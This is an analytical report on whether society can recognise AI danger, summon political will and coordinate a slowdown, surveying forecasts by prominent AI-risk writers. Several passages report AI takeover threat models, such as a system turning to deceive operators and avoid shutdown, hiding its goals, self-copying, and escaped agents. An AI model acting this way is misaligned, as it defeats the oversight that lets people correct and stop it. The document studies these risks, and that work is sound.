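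Carlsmith adds a general factor, "backdrop capacity", which includes wealth, education, the quality of public discussion and how far people can trust their institutions. This could plausibly explain the correlations between the three parts that simple multiplication ignores. A society with trustworthy institutions should find it easier to spot a danger, persuade people to make sacrifices and keep its agreements.

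### Survival stories, where one success is enough

Cappelen and his co-authors consider four ways humanity could survive AI over thousands of years:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI has no goal that leads it to destroy humanity.
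- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any AI that does.

Any one of these would be enough, so humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If *s*₁ to *s*₄ are the chances of success, each assuming that the earlier ones have failed, then

$$P(\text{destruction}) = (1-s_1)(1-s_2)(1-s_3)(1-s_4)$$

If each of the four stories has a 50% chance of coming true, the chance of destruction is 6.25%. At 10% each it is about 66%, and at 90% each it is one in 10,000. Cappelen and colleagues think 90% is unreasonably confident, given the difficulties they find with every story, and conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%.

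The formula is correct because it uses conditional probabilities, but it is easy to put the wrong numbers into it. Suppose there are four stories, and the world is equally likely to be an easy one, where each has an 80% chance of success, or a hard one, where each has a 20% chance. Each story then has a 50% chance overall. All four fail in 0.16% of easy worlds and 41% of hard ones, so the chance of destruction is about 21%. Using 50% for every story would give only 6.25%. Ignoring a shared cause makes success look too likely when only one thing has to go right, as in this example, and too unlikely when everything does.

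Recognition, will and coordination all belong to the second story. According to Cappelen and colleagues, a ban would require decision makers to become convinced that AI is extremely dangerous, judge that its risks outweigh its benefits, and overcome their collective action problem. These conditions correspond closely to those three, though someone can judge a ban worthwhile and still lack the will to make the sacrifices it involves.

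The combined estimate helps show how much civilizational adequacy affects the final outcome. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a technical plateau, a 50% chance of alignment succeeding and a 40% chance of oversight succeeding. Raising the chance of a ban from 12% to 25% would then lower the risk of destruction from about 24% to 20%. If those other three chances were only 10% each, the same improvement would lower the risk from 64% to 55%. Whether governments can agree therefore makes a much bigger difference to the risk estimates of people who expect alignment to fail.

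The four stories leave little room for partial success. A ban has to last for thousands of years, so a five-year slowdown counts as a failed ban, even though it might be what allowed alignment to succeed. The points system handles partial success better because it can add a little coordination to a lot of technical progress.

Success in one story can also make another less likely. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety system that stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because no one is hurt, there is no ban on further research, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the same safeguards and destroys humanity. They think safety advocates should prepare to use accidents and near misses to win support for a ban. They don't conclude that people should let accidents happen whenever they might lead to one, since an accident does harm and may change nothing.

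### Cases that are hard to classify

Like the other divisions, the three-part one has trouble with entangled causes. A lab leader might dismiss evidence of danger because accepting it would mean giving up a fortune. She would stop if she believed the evidence, so this is a failure of recognition. But showing her more evidence may not help, because she has a reason to find fault with it.

One way to investigate is to change the cost of pausing while keeping the evidence the same. If a government offered to compensate her for a pause and she suddenly found the evidence persuasive, her reluctance to lose money had been shaping her belief. She would still have failed to recognize the danger, but the remedy would be compensation. If she accepted the evidence and still refused to stop, the problem would be her will.

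A forecaster should not count that reluctance twice. Suppose half of all leaders are unwilling to make sacrifices, and exactly those leaders talk themselves out of believing in the danger. The other half both believe in the danger and are willing to make sacrifices, so the correct estimate is 50%. Multiplying 50% for recognition by 50% for will gives only 25%.

A leader who says she would gladly stop but that her rivals would cheat may be sincere, or she may have found a respectable excuse. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* describes labs as insincere in their support for a coordinated slowdown while they train and release new models. But a sincere lab would also keep training and releasing models if it feared its rivals.

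A lab's efforts to make a deal possible are more informative. Fortune (2026) quotes Anthropic as wanting a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for pacing as soon as possible. A lab that meant this should be willing to pay for verification research, accept inspectors early and lobby for the necessary law. Anthropic committed to opening its offices to evaluators without waiting for others, and the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Altman also said OpenAI didn't need legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, which makes it harder for the company to use the lack of either as an excuse later.

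A lab could go further and sign a promise to pause that took effect only when its main rivals had signed too. Refusing would be strong evidence that it was insincere, since the promise would never bind it alone. Signing would be weaker evidence of sincerity, because a lab that was sure its rivals would never join could sign without expecting to give anything up.

Simple yes-or-no answers work least well for a state that would accept a short slowdown but not a long one. Amodei has proposed several levels of international agreement, starting with a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons. Joint testing of models before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. DT Next's *Slowdown feasibility* adds that he considers a full pause, or a substantial limit on the overall pace, the hardest of all.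 He thinks states would lose fairly little strategic advantage under the speed limit, and compares it to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side its deterrent.

A government might therefore have plenty of will for a speed limit and none for a pause. The forecaster needs to ask how long a delay safety requires, and estimate will and coordination separately for each answer. These figures are again invented:

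| Delay that safety requires | Chance that it is this long | Recognition | Will, given recognition | Coordination, given both | Chance of an adequate response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few months | 30% | 60% | 80% | not necessary | 48% |
| Three years | 40% | 60% | 70% | 60% | 25% |
| Twenty years | 30% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 2% |

The chance of an adequate response, weighted by how likely each delay is, comes to 25%, as in the earlier calculation. But this civilization would have nearly an even chance against a mild problem and almost none against a severe one, so calling it "25% adequate" would be misleading.

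A long slowdown might not require a long initial commitment. Carlsmith doubts that a single pause is the best model, and prefers a system in which developers have to meet safety standards at every new level of capability. A state could then agree to one step at a time. If it had an independent 90% chance of renewing each year, it would have about a 35% chance of renewing ten times in a row. The true figure could be higher, because after five renewals a state's officials, inspectors and voters would probably be used to the arrangement. It could also be lower, if the sacrifice grew every year and rivals began to expect the state to quit.

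The three-part division still works in these cases, but only as a set of questions to ask in order. The forecaster first has to specify who must act and how long they must delay for safety. She can then ask whether these actors would recognize the danger, whether they would be willing to delay if they did, and whether they could act together if they were all willing. Three percentages that different people estimated separately can't replace this sequence of questions.

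She should also ask whether governments would still be able to act by then. *The Closing Window* (2026), a workshop paper, examines how AI development and world events could make AI harder to restrain, even for willing governments. If the danger became clear only after they had lost the ability to restrain it, the failure would be one of late recognition. But a government could know the danger, be willing to make the sacrifices and have its rivals' agreement, yet no longer be able to locate the computers it had promised to shut down. If there were an 80% chance of avoiding that problem once everything else was in place, her 25% would fall to 20%.

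## What pessimists and moderates say about each part

Writers on AI risk rarely give separate estimates for recognition, will and coordination. They describe what they expect to go wrong, often while arguing about something else, and readers have to work out which part they mean. Several have also changed their minds, so a quotation from 2021 may not reflect what they think now.

### Yudkowsky in 2021

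In an online chat with invited guests in September 2021, one guest asked Yudkowsky whether his grim outlook came mainly from technical difficulties or from social ones, such as coordination. He replied, "Technical difficulties."

He said that even if a few leading AI projects cooperated, somebody else would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) between three months and two years after they did. He thought the leading projects could stop the next group only with a powerful AI of their own, which would be too hard to align in the time available. He did not think a few major governments could stop the next group either, unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it.

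The guest objected that this sounded like a very large coordination problem, since humanity was failing to agree not to build the thing. Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't been considering a humanity with a "collective telepathic hivemind". He had written fiction about a world that halted its computing industry and made powerful computers only at one hidden base, but he thought Earth would never do that. He said the problem was technical relative to any remotely plausible level of coordination.

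Yudkowsky and the guest were describing the same gap. If alignment takes 30 years of work and a second group will build AGI two years after the first, better research could close the gap by shortening the 30 years, and a treaty could close it by lengthening the two. Yudkowsky called the problem technical because he thought nobody could lengthen the two years by much, so his answer also reflected a very low opinion of civilization.

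He also expected many developers not to recognize the danger. He said they would be eager to build an unaligned AGI because they thought it would be exciting or profitable and did not expect it to destroy the world. He pictured DeepMind building AGI first. A cautious lab such as Anthropic might follow and hold back, but within a couple of years Facebook's researchers, hobbyists and intelligence agencies with stolen code would have the technology too. He expected the fourth group to go ahead even if the first three restrained themselves.

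His comments on will were mostly about researchers. They earn status and higher salaries by publishing results, and each publication brings AGI closer. He thought almost nobody would give up a good career to avoid contributing to the end of the world, so he wanted labs to promote people for discoveries they kept secret. Keeping a discovery secret would then require less sacrifice, and so less will.

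Another guest suggested making the public afraid of AI research. Yudkowsky doubted it would help. He thought a delay of three months or two years would be useless without technical progress, and that officials might use the fear to argue that their own country had to build AGI first.

Yudkowsky was less gloomy about the people then leading AI development. In a preface to the published chat, he acknowledged a point from the researcher Andrew Critch that pessimism about coordination can be self-fulfilling. He wrote that some of the top people at DeepMind and Anthropic would probably rather coordinate than destroy the world. He was pessimistic about what would happen once the technology had spread further.

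### Soares in 2022

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares described alignment as a normal problem of mastering a scientific field, of a kind humanity had solved many times. Many people assumed he was pessimistic because he thought alignment was extraordinarily difficult, which he called "flatly false". He thought it might be somewhat harder than physics because intelligence is more complicated, or somewhat easier because people can observe their own minds at work. He expected that researchers would probably have to master the subject before they had much practice with general AI, since an accident could kill everyone within a few years, but even that did not make him lose hope.

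He was less hopeful because almost nobody seemed to be working on the hard parts, and he did not expect most people to see the need until it was too late. The hard part he emphasized was that an AI's abilities may carry over to new situations better than its good behavior does.

Soares imagined a lab called OpenMind that trains AI systems in games and simulations. The systems follow instructions, let operators remove them from a game, and answer moral questions well, so the lab concludes that alignment was easy. Then one system becomes able to reason well about things far outside its training. It keeps its abilities, but it starts trying to avoid shutdown and deceive the operators when that is useful. Soares calls this change the "sharp left turn".

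In the story, OpenMind misreads its evidence, even though it has no rival and nobody there refuses a sacrifice. Soares admitted that most of the advance evidence he expected for his theory was already available, so people who found it unconvincing in 2022 would probably stay unconvinced until too late. A better theory of intelligence could change his own mind, as could AI that passed certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, but he could only hope to recognize those levels when he saw them, which makes his view hard to test.

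Soares and Yudkowsky seem to disagree, though they worked at the same institute and wrote less than a year apart. Much of the difference arises because Soares was considering whether humanity could solve alignment if it tried seriously, while Yudkowsky was considering what would happen in the time he expected people to have. A problem that is ordinary by the standards of science can still be impossible to solve in two years. Soares also thought success would require overcoming both political and technical obstacles, although enough technical mastery might in principle make up for political failure.

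### From alignment research to a treaty

By 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares were asking governments to stop AI development. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, no matter who built it. When the book came out, Yudkowsky told the New York Times that he would count it a success only if it helped bring about an effective international treaty to shut AI down. The Decoder's *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” researchers warn* quotes him as calling anything less "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death". In an interview with the Carnegie Endowment, Soares argued for a binding international freeze on most advanced AI research.

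*The Problem* (Bensinger, Howe and colleagues, 2025), a shorter statement of MIRI's case that Yudkowsky and Soares reviewed, covers all three parts. It argues that even experts who can inspect an AI's internals may fail to recognize that it is a threat. If they do recognize it, a cautious project can halt, but incautious ones will carry on. Clear evidence of danger may not create the political will for an international halt, especially if the economy has come to depend on AI. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if there is no aggressive policy response.

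*The Problem* is also pessimistic about a well-funded crash program to solve alignment. Very few experts can tell a good proposal from a lethal one, and whoever ran the program would need the same expertise to identify those experts among many people with strong incentives to oversell their ideas. Bensinger and colleagues call this an organizational and bureaucratic problem as well as a technical one. They could easily see alignment taking several generations of researchers. If money can't do much to shorten the 30 years in the earlier example, the remaining option is to extend the two years.

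The technical outlook had not improved since 2021. The clearest change was in what Yudkowsky and Soares thought was worth asking of governments. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, had shown the public what AI could do. In 2023 Yudkowsky proposed a worldwide shutdown in TIME magazine, and a few months later leading scientists and the heads of several labs signed the public warning about extinction. Politicians could now at least discuss a treaty that had seemed unrealistic in 2021.

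Experience with politicians seems to have encouraged him too. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) recalls being asked about a proposed national ban on new data centers and answering that a superintelligence could kill people just as easily from a data center abroad. The proposal's backers later added a ban on exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules. He wrote that politicians were, in some cases, "a lot more sensible" than he had once believed. This is a small piece of evidence, since the proposal did not become law, but it bears on whether lawmakers recognize the danger.

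Yudkowsky and Soares report in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, part of the book's online supplement, that various officials in Washington shared their concerns about superintelligence but lacked the power to act unless far more officials, in America and abroad, joined them.

Yudkowsky's main precedent is the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on much of it despite their hostility, because neither country's leaders expected to come out of a nuclear war well. He wants the great powers to have the same attitude to superintelligence and to enforce their treaty. If North Korea, which has around 50 nuclear bombs, built a secret AI data center and diplomacy failed, he would want the great powers to destroy it with conventional weapons. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, but thinks governments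 should accept that risk.

In 2021 he treated governments' reluctance to risk nuclear war as one reason a halt was implausible. By 2026 he was trying to persuade them to accept some of that risk. His treaty therefore requires much more political will than accepting lost revenue or delayed medicines would.

He has not become more hopeful about companies. He argues that the founders of AI companies got where they are partly because they could not see the difficulties, and that anyone who could be talked out of that optimism would be doing something else. In his view, if Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, tried to close the lab, Google would replace him. He also thinks shutting down 5% of AI research would make everyone die slightly later rather than save 5% of humanity.

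*The Problem* proposes that governments begin with an "off switch" for advanced AI. They would track the hardware, confine the most advanced work to a limited number of monitored sites, and decide in advance who could order a shutdown. Bensinger and colleagues hope this will attract people who oppose a full ban, because an off switch would also be useful in a smaller accident. Governments could prepare this way before they had the will to stop AI development, which would help with the problem MIRI later raised in *The Closing Window*.

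In September 2026 Yudkowsky saw a hopeful sign when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (2026). Yudkowsky named the day for him and wished a happy Coxon Day "to all who will one day celebrate it".

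A week later, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, criticized how late the public had learned about OpenAI's escaped agents and how much the first announcements had understated the episode's severity. The public was therefore slow to recognize the danger partly because it had not been told.

Soares, in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, published the same week, observed that a weaker form of his view had become mainstream among AI researchers, who see at least a 10% chance that rushing to build superintelligence will cause human extinction. Despite this wider agreement, his forecast is still bleak. In October he gave better-than-even odds that humanity has less than ten years left, and he had not paid into his retirement account for a decade, according to Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k)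 in a decade*.

### Christiano's concessions and his call for a pause

Christiano disagrees with Yudkowsky about whether researchers can learn from earlier systems, but he concedes much more about governments. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he thinks there is a good chance that the world would respond in a "totally unproductive way" even if everyone agreed that powerful AI was risky. He says a policy of not building it would require international coordination of a kind that has often failed, even when the stakes were unambiguous and the pressure to defect was much smaller.

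In 2019 he had given even odds that humanity would rise to a novel challenge with very large stakes. COVID-19 lowered his confidence, as it lowered Soares's. He also noticed that people who worry about AI accidents tend to focus on accidents that sound realistic and are much less likely to end humanity. He thought this might continue until AI already posed an existential risk.

Christiano was more hopeful than Yudkowsky in one respect, the chance of getting political restrictions on AI. Yudkowsky had often discussed a "pivotal act", in which a lab would use an immensely powerful AI to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one, for example by restricting access to powerful computers. Christiano objected that a lab with that much power could also dictate a new world order, so governments would see it as a threat to their existence and respond strongly. He thought that getting such a restriction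 through ordinary politics would be historically unusual, but still much more likely than Yudkowsky thought survival was. Their disagreement over strategy has narrowed because Yudkowsky now campaigns for a treaty.

Christiano also thought nobody knew how hard alignment was, because society had put very little effort into it and MIRI's failure to solve a problem was weak evidence that others could not. He accepted that alignment might be very hard, and that people might fail to solve it even if it was easy.

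In November 2026, after METR reported that AI progress had roughly doubled in speed, Paul Christiano gave three lectures and was interviewed by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano sees a meaningful risk of an AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Without a slowdown, he gives a one in three chance that within a year there could be a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government. If developers press ahead as fast as they can, he puts the chance of disaster at 50%.

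He now expects recognition to fail inside the labs as well as outside them. He thinks the labs' methods of assessing risk and making decisions are probably not mature enough for them to notice when development starts to go wrong and respond appropriately.

He also worries that a lab could not safely hold a dangerous model back, because its security is too weak. Thieves might steal the model, or the techniques for building it, while the lab studied the risks. This is close to a coordination problem, since the thieves would not be party to any agreement to slow down, but better security would solve it without anyone having to trust a rival.

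Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) reports that Christiano wants to pause improvements to the algorithms behind the most advanced AI until alignment and security are ready. Christiano is still a moderate because he thinks avoiding disaster is realistic, and he has not adopted MIRI's view of the odds. Mowshowitz finds Christiano's description of the world remarkably close, apart from the timing, to one he might have given in 2016. But Christiano now agrees with MIRI, the best-known pessimists, that developers should stop what they are doing, although the halt MIRI wants might last for generations.

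### Shah and Karnofsky on muddling through

Shah, who works at Google DeepMind, has been among the most optimistic people in the field. In a 2019 interview, he put the chance that AI would turn out safe at about 90%, even without extra work by people focused on humanity's long-term future. He expected AI to improve fairly gradually and developers to fix the problems they saw.

This depends on developers recognizing faults but requires very little political will, since a developer has commercial reasons to fix a fault that makes its product unreliable. It is least reassuring about faults that developers can't see or could fix only by giving up a large lead.

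In November 2021 Shah gave three reasons for being more optimistic than Yudkowsky. First, partial safeguards might work for long enough. For example, an AI that only proposed plans, and left people to carry them out, might still be safe when it was capable enough to help prevent others from building something worse. Second, he thought AI might acquire acceptable goals without much effort from its developers. Third, he expected "some coordination to not do the most risky things". He did not say which things, or whether rivals would accept a years-long slowdown.

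Those statements predate ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence of his views in late 2026. In a 2025 paper on technical safety, he and his DeepMind colleagues still assumed that AI would improve without large, sudden jumps, which would let developers test their methods as they went.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, expects less from society than Shah does. In 2023 he argued that humanity had a "nontrivial" chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the people worried about it gained no more influence and made no surprising discoveries. He called this a "minimal-dignity" future, echoing Yudkowsky's proposal that humanity should at least try to die with dignity. A world that handled AI rather badly might still survive if the first AI systems of roughly human ability turned out to be easy to align, because people could then use many copies of them to make later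 systems safe.

Karnofsky wrote that most people advancing AI either did not believe in the existential risk or did not care about it. He did not think a game-theoretic trap explained why they kept going. The first group lacks recognition and the second lacks will, but he did not estimate the size of either. He thought one really convincing demonstration could help, such as researchers catching an apparently well-behaved AI that was secretly looking for chances to misbehave.

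He was fairly hopeful about coordination through voluntary standards. If several top labs promised not to release or greatly enlarge a dangerous model without strong evidence of safety, labs that refused might find it harder to attract staff and customers. Governments could later hire the people who developed the standards and make the standards compulsory. The United States could also use sanctions, threats or cyberattacks to press other countries to comply, without waiting for a treaty.

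Karnofsky knew that the first version of such a standard would be easy to evade, and that a lab could abandon it with no penalty except having to disclose the decision. Anthropic did much the same in February 2026, when it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. This shows how much depends on governments later making such standards compulsory, though it doesn't refute his claim that weak standards are useful.

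He had disclosed a conflict of interest when he made these arguments. His wife is Anthropic's president and a co-founder, and she owned significant stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He joined Anthropic in 2025.

### Carlsmith on political will

In March 2026, Carlsmith judged political will to be the first bottleneck, but he uses the term more broadly than this report does. Much of the growth in will he hopes for would come from changes in what people believe about AI. His bottleneck therefore includes much of recognition, and informing people is one of the remedies he supports.

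He thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilization would already be using quite a lot of restraint, so he does not consider ours adequate. He finds it "decently likely" that governments will seriously regulate domestic AI companies as the technology becomes more disruptive, though he is unsure this will be enough. One of his biggest concerns about strategies that depend on restraint between countries is how unlikely governments are to adopt it.

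Even so, he thinks people dismiss the possibility too quickly. He borrows an example from Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the Allies' mobilization of 60 to 80 million people to win the Second World War. All three writers use the war to argue that humanity can make an enormous effort once it takes a threat seriously.

Carlsmith and MIRI disagree about how to use the time gained through restraint. Carlsmith wants to use it mainly for alignment research, including research by AI systems, and he opposes abandoning that work to campaign for restraint alone. Bensinger and colleagues at MIRI consider it unsound to use unaligned AI to align superintelligence. Carlsmith therefore values a short slowdown much more than MIRI does.

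### Kokotajlo's unlikely plan

Kokotajlo shares the pessimists' view of the default outcome. In July 2026 he said that, under racing conditions, AI systems would more likely than not turn against people. He thinks researchers could probably solve alignment with enough time, but he does not expect them to get that time.

He considers three months of extra time hopelessly short, and he doubts that even a decade would be enough for human researchers working alone. He is more hopeful about a decade if they first build trustworthy AI researchers of roughly human ability, then run vast numbers of them at high speed. That approach is much closer to Carlsmith's plan than to MIRI's.

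On recognition, he shares Yudkowsky's worry that a misaligned AI could hide its goals until it was too late to correct them.

He thinks an AI deal with China has one advantage over nuclear arms control, because each side has reasons to accept limits that don't depend on goodwill toward the other. AI could turn on the country that built it or help a president become a dictator at home. A country's nuclear weapons are very unlikely to turn on it, and a president could not easily use them to become a dictator. These reasons will influence only leaders who believe in at least one of the two dangers from AI.

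Even if governments carried out something like Plan A, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15%. With his 18% estimate that they will, the chance of a successful Plan A is

$$0.18 \times 0.85 \approx 0.15$$

Any further hope has to come from other outcomes, such as a shorter slowdown or alignment being easier than he expects. He recommends the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse.

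### The positions compared

"Silent" in the table means that the statements discussed above do not address the point.

| | Recognition | Coordination | Political will | Latest statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Lab founders cannot see the difficulty; some politicians are more sensible than he expected. | He thought a worldwide halt implausible in 2021 and now considers an enforced treaty essential. | Researchers won't sacrifice their careers; governments must be ready to risk war. | September 2026 |
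| Soares | Most people will see the hard parts too late, though a weaker form of his view is now mainstream. | A binding international freeze is necessary. | He doubts that even a disaster would make governments act. | October 2026 |
| Christiano | Consensus may come late, and labs may not notice when things go wrong. | Very hard, but likelier than Yudkowsky thought in 2022; weak security would undermine a slowdown. | The world may respond unproductively even if it agrees about the risk. | November 2026 |
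| Shah | Developers will notice problems as AI gradually improves, and fix them. | He expects some, on the riskiest actions. | Silent on a costly slowdown. | 2025 |
| Karnofsky | Many people advancing AI do not believe in the risk. | Voluntary standards can spread, and the United States can press other countries to comply. | Many people advancing AI do not care about the risk; silent on whether governments would accept a long halt. | 2023 |
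| Carlsmith | Growing evidence may persuade more people; silent on whether it will do so in time. | More promising within a country than between countries. | The first bottleneck, though it may grow. | March 2026 |
| Kokotajlo | The worst failures may stay hidden until too late. | A verified deal is possible but unlikely. | Silent on its odds apart from those of the whole plan. | August 2026 |

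## Which part accounts for most of the disagreement

A part of adequacy helps explain why pessimists and moderates disagree if they judge it differently and the difference changes their overall estimates. Political will could be the biggest obstacle to a slowdown and still explain none of the disagreement, if both camps were equally gloomy about it. The camps could also disagree sharply about something that hardly affects the outcome, such as whether Congress will hold more hearings.

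### A substitution test

We can check both conditions at once by replacing one of a pessimist's estimates with a moderate's and seeing how far the total moves. The figures below are invented. Each estimate for political will assumes recognition, and each estimate for coordination assumes both recognition and political will.

| | Pessimist | Moderate | Pessimist's total after this swap alone | Multiplied by |
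|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 20% | 60% | 7.2% | 3 |
| Will | 40% | 50% | 3.0% | 1.25 |
| Coordination | 30% | 40% | 3.2% | 1.33 |
| All three | 2.4% | 12% | 12% | 5 |

The pessimist starts at 2.4% and the moderate at 12%, a fivefold difference, and the three multipliers account for all of it:

$$3 \times 1.25 \times 1.33 \approx 5$$

Recognition is the main source of disagreement between these two people. If they settled only that dispute, less than a twofold difference would remain.

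Multipliers are a better measure here than percentage points, because they don't depend on the order of the swaps. Adopting the moderate's figure for recognition adds 4.8 points if the pessimist does it first and 8 points if she does it last, but it triples her total either way.

The result depends entirely on the numbers. Another pessimist might give recognition 50%, will 10% and coordination 48%, which also comes to 2.4%. If she adopted the moderate's figure for will, her total would be five times higher, but adopting his figure for coordination would lower the total. Two people with the same low total may therefore disagree with the same moderate mainly about different parts.

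### The case for each part

The writers in this debate haven't supplied figures for the test, so the choice of chief divider has to rest on their arguments.

The camps' expectations for the next few years differ most on whether people will recognize a decisive failure in time. Pessimists think it may stay hidden until nobody can reverse it, while moderates expect smaller, clumsier failures to appear first. If the pessimists are right, even a government that is willing to act and has reliable treaty partners might never learn that it needed to.

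But a low estimate for recognition can reflect a judgment about machines rather than people. If a superhuman AI can deceive any test, even the best-run civilization would fail to recognize the danger. The camps have also moved closer in their views of people. Christiano now doubts that the labs would notice in time, and Yudkowsky has met politicians who impressed him.

The strongest argument that coordination accounts for most of the disagreement is that people disagree about how many developers have to hold back. Suppose both sides agree that each developer independently has a 90% chance of holding back. A moderate who thinks only three developers matter would put the chance that all of them hold back at 73%, while a pessimist who expects twenty, because the technology will spread, would put it at 12%.

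That argument was more decisive in 2021, when Yudkowsky considered a worldwide halt implausible, than it is now that he campaigns for one. He may not expect to get a treaty, but moderates such as Carlsmith aren't confident about treaties either.

Political will might account for most of the disagreement, because the camps draw opposite lessons from experience. Judging from COVID-19, Soares expects governments to waste their warnings. Carlsmith expects sacrifices that now seem impossible to become acceptable as AI disrupts more of people's lives. Both think there is too little political will now, but they disagree about how much it might grow.

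The camps probably disagree most about recognition and least about political will. This judgment covers only what a few prominent people have written, and it is less certain because Carlsmith's "political will" includes much of recognition.

### How long the slowdown has to last

The two camps are often judging civilization on different tasks, though all of these comparisons assume the task is the same. Plan A would delay superintelligence by about a decade, while some advocates of a longer halt want 25 years or more.

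Their main reason is that they think alignment is much further off. One of them suggested that people might be further from understanding it than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon. He wanted to use the time to enhance human intelligence, so that more capable people could take over the problem. One of Plan A's creators replied that raising the whole world's intelligence by that much was very unlikely even within 60 years. He and his colleagues still consider the longer halt a serious proposal that might be better than their own.

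Any society looks less adequate when the task takes longer. If an agreement had an independent 95% chance of surviving each year, it would have a 60% chance of lasting ten years and a 28% chance of lasting 25. Inspectors' work would also get harder every year, as dangerous models needed less computing power.

The invented civilization in the earlier table of possible delays shows how much this could matter. Suppose a pessimist and a moderate agree on its chances of responding adequately but disagree only about which delay is necessary.

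| Delay that safety requires | Chance of an adequate response, agreed by both | Moderate's chance that it is this long | Pessimist's chance that it is this long |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few months | 48% | 60% | 5% |
| Three years | 25% | 30% | 15% |
| Twenty years | 2% | 10% | 80% |
| Overall chance of an adequate response | | 37% | 8% |

The moderate and the pessimist agree completely about society, yet the moderate's total is about four and a half times the pessimist's. That difference is nearly as large as the one in the substitution test.

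Survey researchers could easily mistake this disagreement about alignment for one about political will. Suppose they asked both people how likely leaders who recognized the danger would be to accept a slowdown of whatever length safety required. Based on the earlier table's figures for will, the moderate would answer 71% and the pessimist about 30%.

Real people do seem to differ in this way, since MIRI expects alignment to take much longer than Carlsmith does. One MIRI staff member has written that, without the premise that nobody will solve alignment in time, he would be much less eager for governments to intervene. Kokotajlo's view is especially informative because he agrees with the pessimists about what will happen by default, but is more hopeful than MIRI about what researchers could do with a decade, even though he doubts that governments will give them that long.

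The length of the delay is only partly a technical matter, though. Someone who doubts that institutions could run a crash program well, as Bensinger and colleagues do, may expect the research itself to take longer. Some of the disagreement about length would then be a disagreement about civilizational adequacy.

Beliefs about alignment matter even more to the chance of catastrophe. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the pessimist from the first test puts the risk at 95% without an adequate slowdown and 30% with one, and the moderate puts it at 20% and 5%. With *A* as the chance of an adequate slowdown,

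$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = (1-A)\times(\text{risk without}) + A\times(\text{risk with})$$

The pessimist's estimates imply a 2.4% chance of a slowdown and an overall risk of 93%, while the moderate's imply 12% and 18%. If the pessimist adopted all three of the moderate's estimates about society, her overall risk would fall only to 87%. If she instead adopted only his two estimates of the danger, it would fall to about 20%.

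In this example, the pessimist and the moderate disagree about the risk of catastrophe almost entirely because they disagree about the technical danger. The pessimist could still think a slowdown would help more than anything else, since a guaranteed one would cut her risk from 93% to 30%.

### What studies of disagreement have found

Several researchers have asked people why they disagree about AI risk, but none of the studies below collected separate estimates of recognition, coordination and will. Most compared worried people with sceptics, who think catastrophe is very unlikely, rather than pessimists with moderates.

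The most intensive study was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The study took place in April and May 2023, soon after the release of GPT-4. The researchers recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting events over a year or two.

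The participants spent eight weeks reading, arguing online and talking in pairs. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31. The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap.

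Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the real world. Learning the answer would narrow the typical pair's disagreement of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points on average, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

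A part of civilizational adequacy helps explain the disagreement about catastrophe only if the two groups differ on it and it affects their estimates. The concerned group gave an 80% chance that the US government would require testing of AI systems before their release, and the sceptics gave 10%. But learning whether it did so would not have changed the median estimate of catastrophe in either group.

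The two groups nearly agreed on how likely governments were to enforce an international pause of at least six months, at 5% and 3%. They differed more on how much it would reduce the risk. The median concerned participant would have put the risk at 9% after such a pause and about 22% without one, while the sceptics' figure would have stayed near 0.1%.

Six concerned participants became less worried during the project, and three of them attributed this to policy responses. One lowered their estimate from 60% to 30%, partly because growing public awareness had made coordination and a slowdown seem more likely. This is direct evidence that beliefs about adequacy can change a person's overall estimate, but the explanation combines competence, coordination and political will.

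Rosenberg and colleagues found the same mixture in the written arguments. Much of the disagreement fell into four areas, including whether society would respond adequately. Sceptics expected people to notice early harm and react to it, as an immune system does, and thought governments were usually good at regulation. Concerned participants replied that regulation tends to follow accidents, that global efforts on nuclear weapons and climate change had fallen short, and that companies gain by taking risks with everyone else's safety. Those replies concern recognition, coordination and the incentives that weaken will, but the researchers didn't measure how much each contributed to the disagreement.

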